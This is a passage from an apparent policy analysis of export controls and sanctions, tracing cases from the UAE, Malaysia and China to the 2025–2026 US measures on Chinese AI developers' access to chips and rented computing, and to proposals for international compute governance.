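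Another explanation is nuclear power. The paper *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* attributes the country's progress mainly to its need to show that goods for its planned reactors would not end up in a neighbour's weapons programme. But the UAE made its main nonproliferation commitments in April 2008, according to Early's *Export Control Development in the United Arab Emirates*, a year after the cabinet approved the draft law. The reactors therefore explain the later improvements to the system better than they explain the law itself.

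Commerce soon returned to naming companies. In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) proposed a general power to require licences for particular foreign parties without burdening "entire destinations". It adopted that power in August 2008 by expanding the Entity List, and later described the Mayrow order as an ad hoc measure that predated the expansion. The modern list, which covers far more than weapons of mass destruction, grew partly out of the Dubai cases.

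### Enforcement in the Emirates

The UAE acted on its new law almost immediately, closing 40 companies in September 2007 on suspicion of illegal exports to Iran and other countries. The law covered free zones, brokers and goods in transit, and violators faced at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams (about $140,000), or both, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

But the United Arab Emirates still had no working licensing system. At a workshop with American officials, the Emirati delegation asked how to structure one, according to a diplomatic cable that Scoop published as *Cablegate*. The Americans praised the law as the first of its kind in the region and said it provided a sufficient legal basis, but the detailed regulations had yet to follow. The government amended the law in 2008 and set up a licensing committee in 2009.

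In February 2008 Emirati officials told an American delegation that they were enforcing the law. They had sent one ship's cargo back to Malaysia and were holding cargo from four other interceptions, according to the US Embassy in Abu Dhabi (2008). Prosecutions were harder. A case over zirconium, a metal used in nuclear reactors, reached trial, but the court had dismissed it by July 2009, according to a cable published by WikiLeaks (2009).

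In *Export Control Regulations in the United Arab Emirates*, Malkawi (2019) described enforcement as ad hoc and mostly prompted by tips from friendly governments. The UAE had never published the names of the people and companies it penalized, so other traders could not learn from their example. Each of the seven emirates also ran its own customs service, and nobody had clearly divided the work between them and the federal ministries.

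The trade continued in the meantime. According to the FBI, a network that included a Dubai-based company obtained more than 105,000 parts for Iran from October 2007 to June 2011. Another dealer sent at least seven shipments of vacuum-pump equipment, which can be used to enrich uranium, through an Emirati free zone between December 2007 and November 2008. *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (Katzman 2010) still described controls on sensitive technology as relatively lax.

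Part of the explanation is political. The Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* describes a country caught between the United States, which protects it, and Iran, a powerful neighbour it does not want to antagonize. Passing a law was an easy way to please Washington, but repeatedly closing Iranian businesses would have lost Dubai money and goodwill. By withdrawing the threat when the cabinet approved a draft, the Commerce Department got a law quickly but gave up its best means of pressing for enforcement.

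### The 2026 upgrade

Nineteen years later, in July 2026, the UAE received a substantial reward when the United States eased its export rules for the country. Until then, the rules had treated it as both "a close U.S. security partner" and a serious diversion risk, as Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) pointed out. The Commerce Department had placed it in two groups of countries that raised concerns about missiles and chemical or biological weapons, so an American company needed an individual licence even to show some drones at an Emirati defence fair.

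On July 10, 2026, Commerce moved the UAE out of both groups and into one of its most favoured. That would normally let exporters send many sensitive goods there without individual licences, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that Commerce limited the main exemption to recipients it had approved by name.

It did the same for advanced AI chips. The approved recipients are Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and eight large American technology companies, by CM Trade Law's count. Everyone else in the country, including state-owned corporations, still needs a licence. The approval of the two Emirati companies expires on April 6, 2027, unless they "become US companies" or Commerce gives further notice. Commerce does not explain in the rule what becoming a US company involves.

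Better export controls alone do not explain the upgrade. Commerce cited the UAE's commitment to protect American technology, but also its defence partnership with the United States and its support for an American military operation. The UAE had also agreed to match its AI projects at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. In January 2026, six months before the upgrade, the State Department had penalized an Emirati company under INKSNA.

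Commerce approved chip buyers by name, which suggests that it trusted the Emirati government more than the country's companies in general. This approach also allows a narrower penalty. If an approved company diverts chips, Commerce can revoke that company's approval instead of downgrading the whole country, as it would have done under the 2007 proposal.

### Malaysia after the Khan affair

The Khan network used Malaysia to manufacture goods as well as ship them. In 2002 and 2003, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) sent four shipments of centrifuge components to a Dubai trading company. Lieggi (2010), in *From Proliferator to Model Citizen?*, reports that the factory's owners and workers thought they were making equipment for the oil and gas industry. Khan's associates directed the work, and few people at the factory knew what the parts were for.

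The Malaysian police published their account of the affair in February 2004, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 two months later. Malaysia reported to the UN that October but did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. The six-year gap makes it hard to attribute the law to public exposure of the affair alone.

Many Southeast Asian governments gave export controls low priority, according to Lieggi. They suspected the controls protected rich countries' industries, and some argued they had nothing sensitive enough to control. They saw Resolution 1540 as an obligation that supplier states had imposed without funding it.

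American attention to Malaysia increased shortly before the Act. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks*, cites diplomatic cables from 2008 and 2009 about Malaysia-based companies seeking German, Swiss, French and Japanese goods for Iran. In 2009 American officials warned banks in Kuala Lumpur about accounts held by North Korean arms companies. That November Robert Einhorn, by then the State Department's special adviser on nonproliferation, met officials from Malaysia's trade ministry, central bank and nuclear licensing board.

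American threats of sanctions or American prosecutions could plausibly explain the Act, and the 2009 visits are consistent with either. But the public record contains no equivalent of the Country Group C proposal in the UAE's case, which stated a penalty and was withdrawn once the government acted. The evidence that pressure led to the Act is therefore weaker than in the UAE's case.

Some of the Iranian business may have moved to Malaysia because Dubai had become riskier. The Mayrow orders and the Emirati law date from 2006 and 2007, and the cables about Malaysian companies date from 2008 and 2009. In September 2009 Burns's blog called Malaysia a fast-growing diversion point for exports to Iran. The dates fit this explanation, but the leaked cables are an incomplete record, and nobody has shown that particular buyers moved from one country to the other.

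Salisbury's main finding suggests that any new law would have a limited effect. He studied the Khan network and Iranian and North Korean operations in Malaysia, and concluded that a country's level of development and the smugglers' personal connections often mattered as much as weak regulation. The Khan network, for example, needed a workshop that could machine precise parts, and a poorer country with even weaker laws might not have had one. Malaysia could require licences, but it could not easily remove the skills and friendships that brought the network there, and it would not have wanted to lose the skills.

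There is some evidence of later enforcement. Malaysia says it intercepted a North Korean arms shipment to Thailand in 2011. But North Korean arms dealers kept visiting Malaysia between 2012 and 2015, and Glocom was still using Malaysian companies when news reports exposed it in 2017.

### China's missile pledges

China made its missile promises in return for relief from sanctions. In 1991, under American pressure, it agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. After China confirmed this in 1992, Washington waived the sanctions it had imposed in June 1991. In November 1992, China delivered M-11 missiles to Pakistan. The M-11 is a solid-fuelled, short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, and Pakistan was developing such a warhead at the time.

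In August 1993 the United States responded with new sanctions. In 1994 China promised again to restrict its missile exports, and Washington waived those sanctions too. In 2000 China pledged for a third time, promising not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable missiles, and Washington waived penalties for earlier transfers. The United States sanctioned China again within a year.

The United States had thus given China sanctions relief three times for overlapping promises, but China's behaviour did change. By the mid-1990s, according to Lieggi, it had stopped authorizing exports of complete missile systems. Lincy also found that major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after the series of pledges. Because the promises overlapped, however, a sceptic could conclude that China was being rewarded repeatedly for the same concession, the danger that critics saw in rewarding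 Russia.

China reportedly sold Saudi Arabia a medium-range missile, the DF-21, in 2007. Beijing has not confirmed the sale, but Lincy thought it could not have happened without the state's involvement. China has also exported armed drones with ranges and payloads at or near the regime's strictest limits. Its promises therefore seem to have stopped the sales Washington watched most closely but left it room to make others.

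American pressure also influenced China's chemical controls. Chinese officials considered sales of chemicals to Iran legitimate because China and Iran both belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention. But at a 1998 summit between Presidents Jiang Zemin and Bill Clinton, China announced that it had agreed to control additional chemicals from the Australia Group's list.

Lieggi names two other causes of the wider reform. China came to see the spread of weapons as a danger to itself, and its leaders wanted other countries to regard it as a responsible power. By the late 1990s it had joined treaties that it had once dismissed as American and Soviet tools. This change of outlook would explain why China made lasting rules as well as promises, but the pledges followed American sanctions so closely that outlook cannot be the whole explanation. (The 1996 ring-magnet pledge also followed an American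 threat.)

### The regulations of 2002

In 2002 China published lists of controlled goods and rules covering nuclear, chemical, biological, missile and conventional military exports. The written rules largely matched those of the main supplier states. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, but doubts about China's enforcement held up its application to the Missile Technology Control Regime.

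Lieggi examined three companies that China punished publicly between 2006 and 2008. All three were private and had tried to export chemicals or chemical equipment, probably to North Korea or Iran.

| Company | Goods | Publicly reported penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jilin Tumen Chemical | 10 tonnes of sodium cyanide | Fine of about $6,250 |
| Shanghai Smart Chemical | 2 tonnes of potassium bifluoride | Fine of about $1,500, two-year ban on sensitive exports |
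| Zibo Chemet | Glass-lined chemical equipment | Fine of about $60,000 |

In each case the tip came from the United States. China's willingness to act on American information was an improvement, but its reliance on that information showed that Chinese customs officers were finding little by themselves. The commerce ministry had only eight to ten people working on licences, no more than in 2004. An encouraging exception came in July 2009, when customs officers at Dandong used their own risk assessment to find about 65 kilograms of vanadium, a metal that hardens steel for missiles, hidden in fruit boxes bound for North Korea.

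The fines were too small to deter a profitable exporter. Losing the right to export was a more serious penalty, and the threat of an export ban may have persuaded Zibo Chemet to start an internal compliance programme. The company still kept appearing on American sanctions lists until December 2011, although some of those listings may have concerned older shipments.

Chinese officials told Lieggi that they had other cases they did not publicize, including two people who received prison sentences of eight or nine years. They kept cases secret partly because publicizing an accidental violation could expose the company to American sanctions. The United States wanted China to publish its cases so that other exporters would take notice, but American sanctions discouraged China from doing so. It might have helped if the United States had promised not to penalize a firm again for a violation its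 home state had already punished. American missile law offers something similar to members of the missile regime.

China was even less willing to discipline its large state companies. Lieggi found that the controls fell disproportionately on private exporters, because some state firms had enough political influence to avoid them. Norinco had improved its compliance, but mainly because it valued the American market.

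### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

The UAE never appeared in Country Group C, so a list of the state penalties that Washington imposed in 2007 would omit the threatened penalty that probably had the clearest effect.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, examines governments that might seek nuclear weapons. A government that depends on the United States and expects sanctions may never start a weapons programme, so Washington has nothing to punish. The governments that go ahead are often those that have little to lose from sanctions or that underestimated the threat. Imposed sanctions then look ineffective because they fall mostly on the countries least likely to yield.

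His argument applies only partly to export laws. A government that gives up its own bomb is making a decision about its survival and its army, which it can usually carry out. To keep a promise to police its exporters, it has to control thousands of companies, some of which will hide what they are doing. It may also lose little by passing a law and then not enforcing it. A threat of sanctions can therefore succeed in getting a law passed, leaving no sanctions to count, while most of the forbidden trade continues.

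Officials could also misuse this argument by crediting every law abroad to a threat that nobody can see. Researchers therefore need evidence that the government knew of the threat, wanted to avoid it and acted soon afterwards. That evidence is fairly good for the UAE and less clear for Malaysia.

### When state penalties work

Kilcrease compared 20 American campaigns of economic pressure to find what distinguished the successes from the failures. She rated each on 11 criteria, such as whether the goal was realistic, allies took part and officials enforced the measures. Five campaigns succeeded, nine failed and six had mixed results. The five successes targeted apartheid in South Africa, Libya's terrorism, Libya's weapons programmes, Iran's nuclear programme before the 2015 deal, and access to AI chips and chipmaking technology.

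All five successes had clear and realistic goals, and none of the failures did. Four of the five also tied relief at least partly to a change in the target's behaviour. The exception was the chip controls, which aim to deny China technology rather than change its policy. The United States did not act alone in any of the five, but in most of them its allies gave only partial support.

Officials also had to consider how the target's leaders saw their own interests. A demand that threatens a regime's survival can harden its resistance, as in North Korea and Cuba. Libya's leader gave up his weapons programmes when he judged that foreign investment would do more than the weapons to keep him in power.

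The threat to the UAE meets most of these conditions. Washington asked for something specific, withdrew the threat when it got it, and did not endanger the ruling families. It acted without allies, but its demand was much smaller than those in Kilcrease's successful campaigns, since passing a new statute is a small concession compared with ending apartheid. The Chinese pledges fit less well because China received relief after making promises, before anyone knew whether it would keep them.

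Her ratings show a pattern but don't prove a cause. She chose the cases to represent major disputes between states and judged both the conditions and the results herself. She looked only at campaigns that went ahead, so her sample has the gap Miller described.

According to Kilcrease, the United States has often sanctioned individual Chinese companies for helping other countries evade sanctions, but has been reluctant to confront the Chinese state's broader support for those countries. In the 1990s, Washington could still threaten to withhold export credit or satellites that China wanted. Such threats would be riskier now that China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

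### Did the laws reduce the trade?

The evidence is best for large, conspicuous sales by state companies. China apparently stopped exporting complete ballistic missiles to Iran and Pakistan, and its state nuclear firms no longer supply facilities outside international inspection with fissile material or the equipment to make it. Beijing could do this largely by giving orders to a few companies. Lincy notes, however, that the state exporter Wuhan Sanjiang shipped parts for missile transporters and launchers to a Pakistani buyer as late as 2017.

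American prosecutors alleged that Zongcheng Yi, a private trader in Guangzhou, conspired between 2008 and 2011 to send Iran special steel, lathes and vacuum pumps through Hong Kong. In 2020 they moved to drop the case because they were unlikely to catch him. From 2011 to 2017, another network used front companies in China to obtain goods including a precision lathe and a table for testing missile guidance systems.

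Many such goods fall just below the technical limits on control lists, so a trader may not need a licence. A government can close this gap with a catch-all rule, which covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects that they are for a weapons programme. But officials can apply it only if they investigate the customer. Lincy found that the Chinese government neither prevented nor punished most of this private trade.

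Counts of known cases roughly indicate where procurement went. A 2015 study cited by Salisbury examined 122 cases of Iranian procurement and found 38 in China, 13 in the UAE, three in Malaysia, and two involving both Malaysia and Singapore. These figures do not separate the years before each law from the years after, and they include only discovered cases. A country's record may even appear to worsen when it improves its inspections, because it finds more shipments.

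In the UAE, illegal trade became riskier at most, judging by the record. The Wisconsin Project found that interceptions had increased since 2007, and the 40 closures must have cost some traders money. But one network evidently adapted, since it could still move 105,000 parts through Dubai's region over the next four years.

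## Measures against Chinese AI developers in 2025 and 2026

A Chinese AI developer can use American chips without shipping anything, by renting time on computers in Malaysia or Singapore, whereas Iran's suppliers had to move parts through Dubai, where an inspector could in principle find them. American export rules allowed such rentals until November 2026. By then the US government had put one leading Chinese developer on the Entity List and held off listing another, but neither decision affected the rented computers.

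### What a developer needs from abroad

Developers train large AI models on specialized chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and the United States bans sales of the most advanced to China. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply such chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary abroad. Some direct sales to China have become easier, however, because officials have considered them case by case since January under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

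A developer can also rent computing power by sending its program and data over the internet to a data centre abroad, which trains the model and sends it back. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note, traces this gap in the export rules to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau concluded that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. The bureau repeated that view in 2014. So although an exporter needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese developer's own data centre in Malaysia, a Malaysian company could install the same chips and rent them to the developer.

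Developers also use a technique called distillation, in which they put a large number of questions to a rival's stronger model and train their own model to give similar answers. They still need chips for the training, but they save some of the expense of working out how to produce good answers. Export licences do little to prevent this, because a developer can use what looks like an ordinary customer's account. The company that runs the stronger model has to notice the pattern of use and cut the customer off.

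The table matches each measure to the need it restricts. It includes the safeguards that American AI companies adopted themselves.

| Measure | Date | Target | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Zhipu (Z.AI) | January 2025 | One developer | Chips and other American goods |
| Entity List entries for DeepSeek and over 100 others | Approved in 2025, still on hold in June 2026 | Named Chinese firms | Nothing so far |
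| Sanctions over stolen trade secrets | October 2026 | Five firms linked to Linwei Ding | None of the three needs directly |
| Rule on overseas data centres | November 2026 | Chinese customers everywhere, and five transit states | Rented computing power, and chips that might reach China through those states |
| Entity List entries for Megaspeed and others | November 2026 | Seven firms in Southeast Asia | Chips for a company that rents out computing power |
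| Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | In place before the November rule | Customers who distil their models | Answers from stronger models |

### Zhipu and DeepSeek

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also known as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025. The company has kept releasing models. It released GLM-5.4 on November 23, 2026, and is working on a much larger successor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

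The listing probably mattered less to Zhipu than the cutoffs did to ZTE, because even unlisted Chinese developers already needed a licence for the most advanced chips. A listing makes refusal more likely and extends the licence requirement to other American goods, but it did not stop Zhipu from renting chips. While the affiliates rule is suspended, a listing also does not cover a developer's unlisted subsidiaries. Zhipu's later releases show that the listing did not stop its progress, but nobody can say how fast it would have advanced otherwise.

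DeepSeek, a better-known developer, was still not on the list in mid-2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that a committee of US agencies had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The committee's approval normally leads to a listing, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

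This weakens one of the Treasury's main arguments for company sanctions, that Washington can punish a firm without quarreling with its home state. American officials expected trouble with China and stopped before listing DeepSeek, so China did not have to defend the company as it had defended ZTE.

Not listing DeepSeek may still have been reasonable. If Zhipu's experience is a guide, a listing would have done little to slow DeepSeek, and China could have responded with new limits on rare earths. This reasoning applies less well to CXMT. A chipmaker needs a steady supply of specialized machinery and parts, much of it American, so a listing could have hurt CXMT more than it would have hurt a developer that rents its computers.

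### The firms linked to Linwei Ding

On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted that January of stealing AI secrets. Ding had founded one of them, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and claimed it could reproduce Google's AI computing infrastructure. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets.

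The other four companies are less directly connected to the theft. MiraclePlus, a start-up programme, gave Zhisuan its first capital in return for a share of the company, and the remaining three have links to MiraclePlus. The department sanctioned them on the same logic as the 2005 order on weapons proliferators, which also covers firms that finance proliferators. The sanctions might make Chinese investors ask founders where their technology came from. They do not cut off Zhisuan's rented computing or its access to other companies' models, and they cannot recover what Ding took.

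The criminal case was a weaker deterrent than it seemed after the conviction. The judge dismissed the economic espionage charges but left the charges of trade secret theft, and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, compared with nine years for Sihai Cheng. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

China's commerce ministry defended the companies within a day. It called the sanctions "egregious", denied that stolen secrets had contributed to China's progress in AI, and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

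### The rule on overseas data centres

The Trump administration turned to rented computing in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its main provision applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

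Officials will decide applications case by case. They exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, which they consider a smaller threat to national security.

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. A data centre would reach the threshold with about 750 H100s serving Chinese customers, or with fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. Leading developers train their largest models on many thousands of chips, so renting slightly fewer would not keep them under the limit.

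They could try to spread the work over several sites, but Morrison Foerster explained that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share work and copy data as one system. Small, unconnected sites would escape the limit but would be less useful for training, because the chips that train a large model usually have to exchange data constantly.

A front company is a more practical way around the rule. The rule covers indirect access and directs data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, but hidden owners can defeat these checks, as they can under Treasury's 50 percent rule. The exemption could be similarly hard to enforce, because a data centre would need to check whether a customer is ranking videos or training a model.

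The rule also penalizes transit states by requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence, while an American competitor in the same town does not have to.

Finally, under the rule, Commerce will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further chip licence requirements or a lower status in the export system, the opposite of what the United Arab Emirates had received in July. This resembles a penalty for breaching the duty of care in Resolution 1540. Commerce could instead list the foreign companies involved, or do both.

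### When it took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated November 15. Morrison Foerster says the bureau filed the rule for public inspection on November 16. Under its text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on November 19. However, an Associated Press story published by ABC News on November 16, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), said the rule had taken effect immediately.

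Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legal status of past arrangements of this kind open to challenge.

Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) noted that Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen that Thursday, the day the rule took effect, and that he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. If the rule was partly a bargaining position, Washington might later suspend it in return for something, as it did with the affiliates rule. Companies that expect this have less reason to give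 up their Chinese customers permanently.

### Megaspeed and the seven listings

Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. Before November 2026, American export rules generally did not cover renting out the computers, though shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal.

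Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed says that Huang left in August 2025 and that no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. By late November 2026 no criminal charges were publicly known.

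Commerce waited 17 months after the inspection before listing Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that it had acted late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, the same concern that reportedly protected DeepSeek. By then the subject had become hard to ignore, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. Nvidia had also already refused to sell to Megaspeed, which ended the direct sales a listing would have restricted but could not stop other companies from reselling Nvidia chips to it.

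| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | Malaysia says it is considering a law to supervise data centres and advanced chips |
| 16 | Commerce files the data-centre rule, and Commerce and Justice publish a history of the Megaspeed investigation |
| 19 | The data-centre rule takes effect |
| 23 | Commerce files the listings of seven firms |
| 24 | Malaysia announces a warning to its data centres, and Alibaba rejects the listing of its subsidiary |
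| 25 | The Federal Register is due to publish the listings |

The listings took effect on the day of filing, according to the Japanese news report *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They cover Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four related companies in the region, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. All seven now need a licence for anything subject to American export rules, and officials will normally refuse it.

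Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes Commerce's stated reason for the listings, a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion. Under that standard, Commerce did not have to prove that anyone had diverted a chip. Officials can act before a trial, but a firm has no specific allegation to answer.

The list seems to contain at least one mistake. It places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry said the company was not a Malaysian entity. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Exporters who screen customers by name will still find it, but a search by country could miss it.

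### Alibaba's denial

Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and said it would seek "all legal avenues" to defend itself. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) also describes corporate records that link Apex to Megaspeed. In June 2024 Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security for its obligations under a contract. According to a *New York Times* report that Tan cites, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

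The denial and these reports can all be true, because if the chips stayed in Johor and Alibaba used them over the internet, nobody sent them to China. The harder legal question is whether an exporter supplied the chips *for* a Chinese company, which would have required a licence even before the new rule. A loan secured on the equipment suggests that Apex was more than an ordinary customer, but it does not settle that question.

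Because of the listing, Apex would apparently need an American licence to take possession of any American chips among the equipment serving as security if Speedmatrix defaulted. The Entity List covers transfers within a country as well as exports.

### Malaysia's response

On November 24 the Malaysian trade ministry said that the country's investment agency would notify all data-centre operators of the listings and advise them not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with services. The advice was not binding, but the ministry promised action against anyone who had broken the law. In a more general response, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country's investigation of Megaspeed was continuing and that he did not want companies to use Singapore "as a conduit" around American controls.

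Malaysia's advice covered the same seven firms and came a day after Commerce listed them, so the listing clearly determined which firms the advice named and when it came. The listing alone does not explain why Malaysia was willing to act. Malaysia had already said on November 12 that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of high-performance chips, according to the Korean report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). That was four days before Commerce filed the data-centre rule and eleven days before it listed Megaspeed. Malaysia also had some experience controlling such trade under its 2010 export law.

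By November 24, Malaysian companies had needed licences for advanced chips under the rule for five days, and Washington had threatened harsher measures against countries that tolerated evasion. Malaysia's government therefore had good reason to look cooperative even if it cared little about Megaspeed.

Malaysia also had a lot to lose. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion of the investments it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2 percent of the total, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). American companies were the largest foreign investors in the country, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China. In the model of a home state's choice, policing took very little effort, because the agency only had to write to operators, while a state penalty could have caused a very large loss, so even a small chance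 of further American measures would have been enough to justify policing.

The advice does not show how firmly Malaysia will act when enforcement means giving up some Chinese business. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new rules. Other industry sources expected data centres with a wider range of customers to suffer less.

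Brazil is a useful comparison because the country rule covers it but none of the seven listed firms is there. If Brazil also starts to supervise its data centres more closely, the rule probably explains much of Malaysia's response. If Brazil does nothing, the listing may have mattered more, although Malaysia's larger exposure to Chinese customers could also explain the difference.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

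Two Chinese developers reported to be in difficulty show how losing access to stronger models differs from losing rented computers. The Business Times based its account on anonymous sources familiar with the companies. Z.AI did not immediately comment.

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by November 26. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic had been strengthening those safeguards, and The Business Times concluded that their efforts had already slowed Chinese developers.

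The new rule is unlikely to explain a delay that was already under way, because it had been in force for only a week and existing services had until February to get a licence. Its effect on Z.AI was still a forecast. The company had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, and the source said the restrictions could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

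Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The rule does not necessarily cut off all access, since officials can grant licences and data centres may supply Chinese companies below the threshold. But cautious data centre operators might drop their Chinese customers before anyone requires them to, as banks have done under the threat of secondary sanctions.

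The market showed some early signs of such a retreat. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The 7 percent drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but rental prices can also fall when more chips become available.

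Developers can also adapt. Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If that proves true in use, the company can offset part of the lost computing power by training smaller models.

The people who described the delays may also have had reasons to stress American obstacles over the company's own technical problems. A late release of GLM-5.5 therefore will not by itself show that the new rule worked. Better evidence would be a record of when Z.AI lost particular computers, whether it found others, and how much of the training remained at the time.

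## Whom to penalize under an international AI agreement

Z.AI could lose its rented computers without breaking any rule that China has accepted. The American measures of 2025 and 2026 serve American security policy. They restrict Chinese developers no matter how carefully they test their models, without limiting what American developers may train. Washington can impose or suspend the measures without proving a breach, and other states have no duty to help.

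Several states could enforce a shared rule only after agreeing on a limit for all developers, including their own, and on who decides whether a developer has exceeded it. Other governments would then have more reason to support a penalty, but the government imposing it would need evidence and would have to accept the same treatment.

The United States and China are far from such a rule, as their recent agreements on AI do not limit training. Their September summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and plans for a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in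 charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Who pays under the published proposals

Researchers have nevertheless designed several binding agreements, one of which would penalize the state. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state without certified regulation of its AI developers. The ban would hurt every developer in that state, including careful ones, and would end once the state complied. The agreement is aimed at "compute havens", countries that attract developers with lax rules.

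Belfield thinks such a ban would work because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations make old ones outdated within a few years, or even months. The agreement would also need only a few active members, since the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But states without certification might resent the division, as critics of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty resent its distinction between states that may and may not have nuclear weapons.

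An international agency modelled on the IAEA would issue the certificates. Belfield's version would monitor companies and their data centres. Others have suggested an agency that certifies whole jurisdictions, so a country could lose its certificate because of one company's breach. Neither agency would necessarily punish anyone. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the IAEA can only report a violation to the Security Council. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002, but the agreement limiting it was not reached until 2015.

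*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs, and most of its penalties would fall on firms. Regulators could fine a data centre, revoke a chipmaker's licence, bar a developer from cloud computing or stop exports to it. They could also require chips that run only under a renewable licence, then disable chips a developer already has by refusing to renew it. The proposal is weak against home states because the international body that tracks the chips might have no formal authority over sovereign governments.

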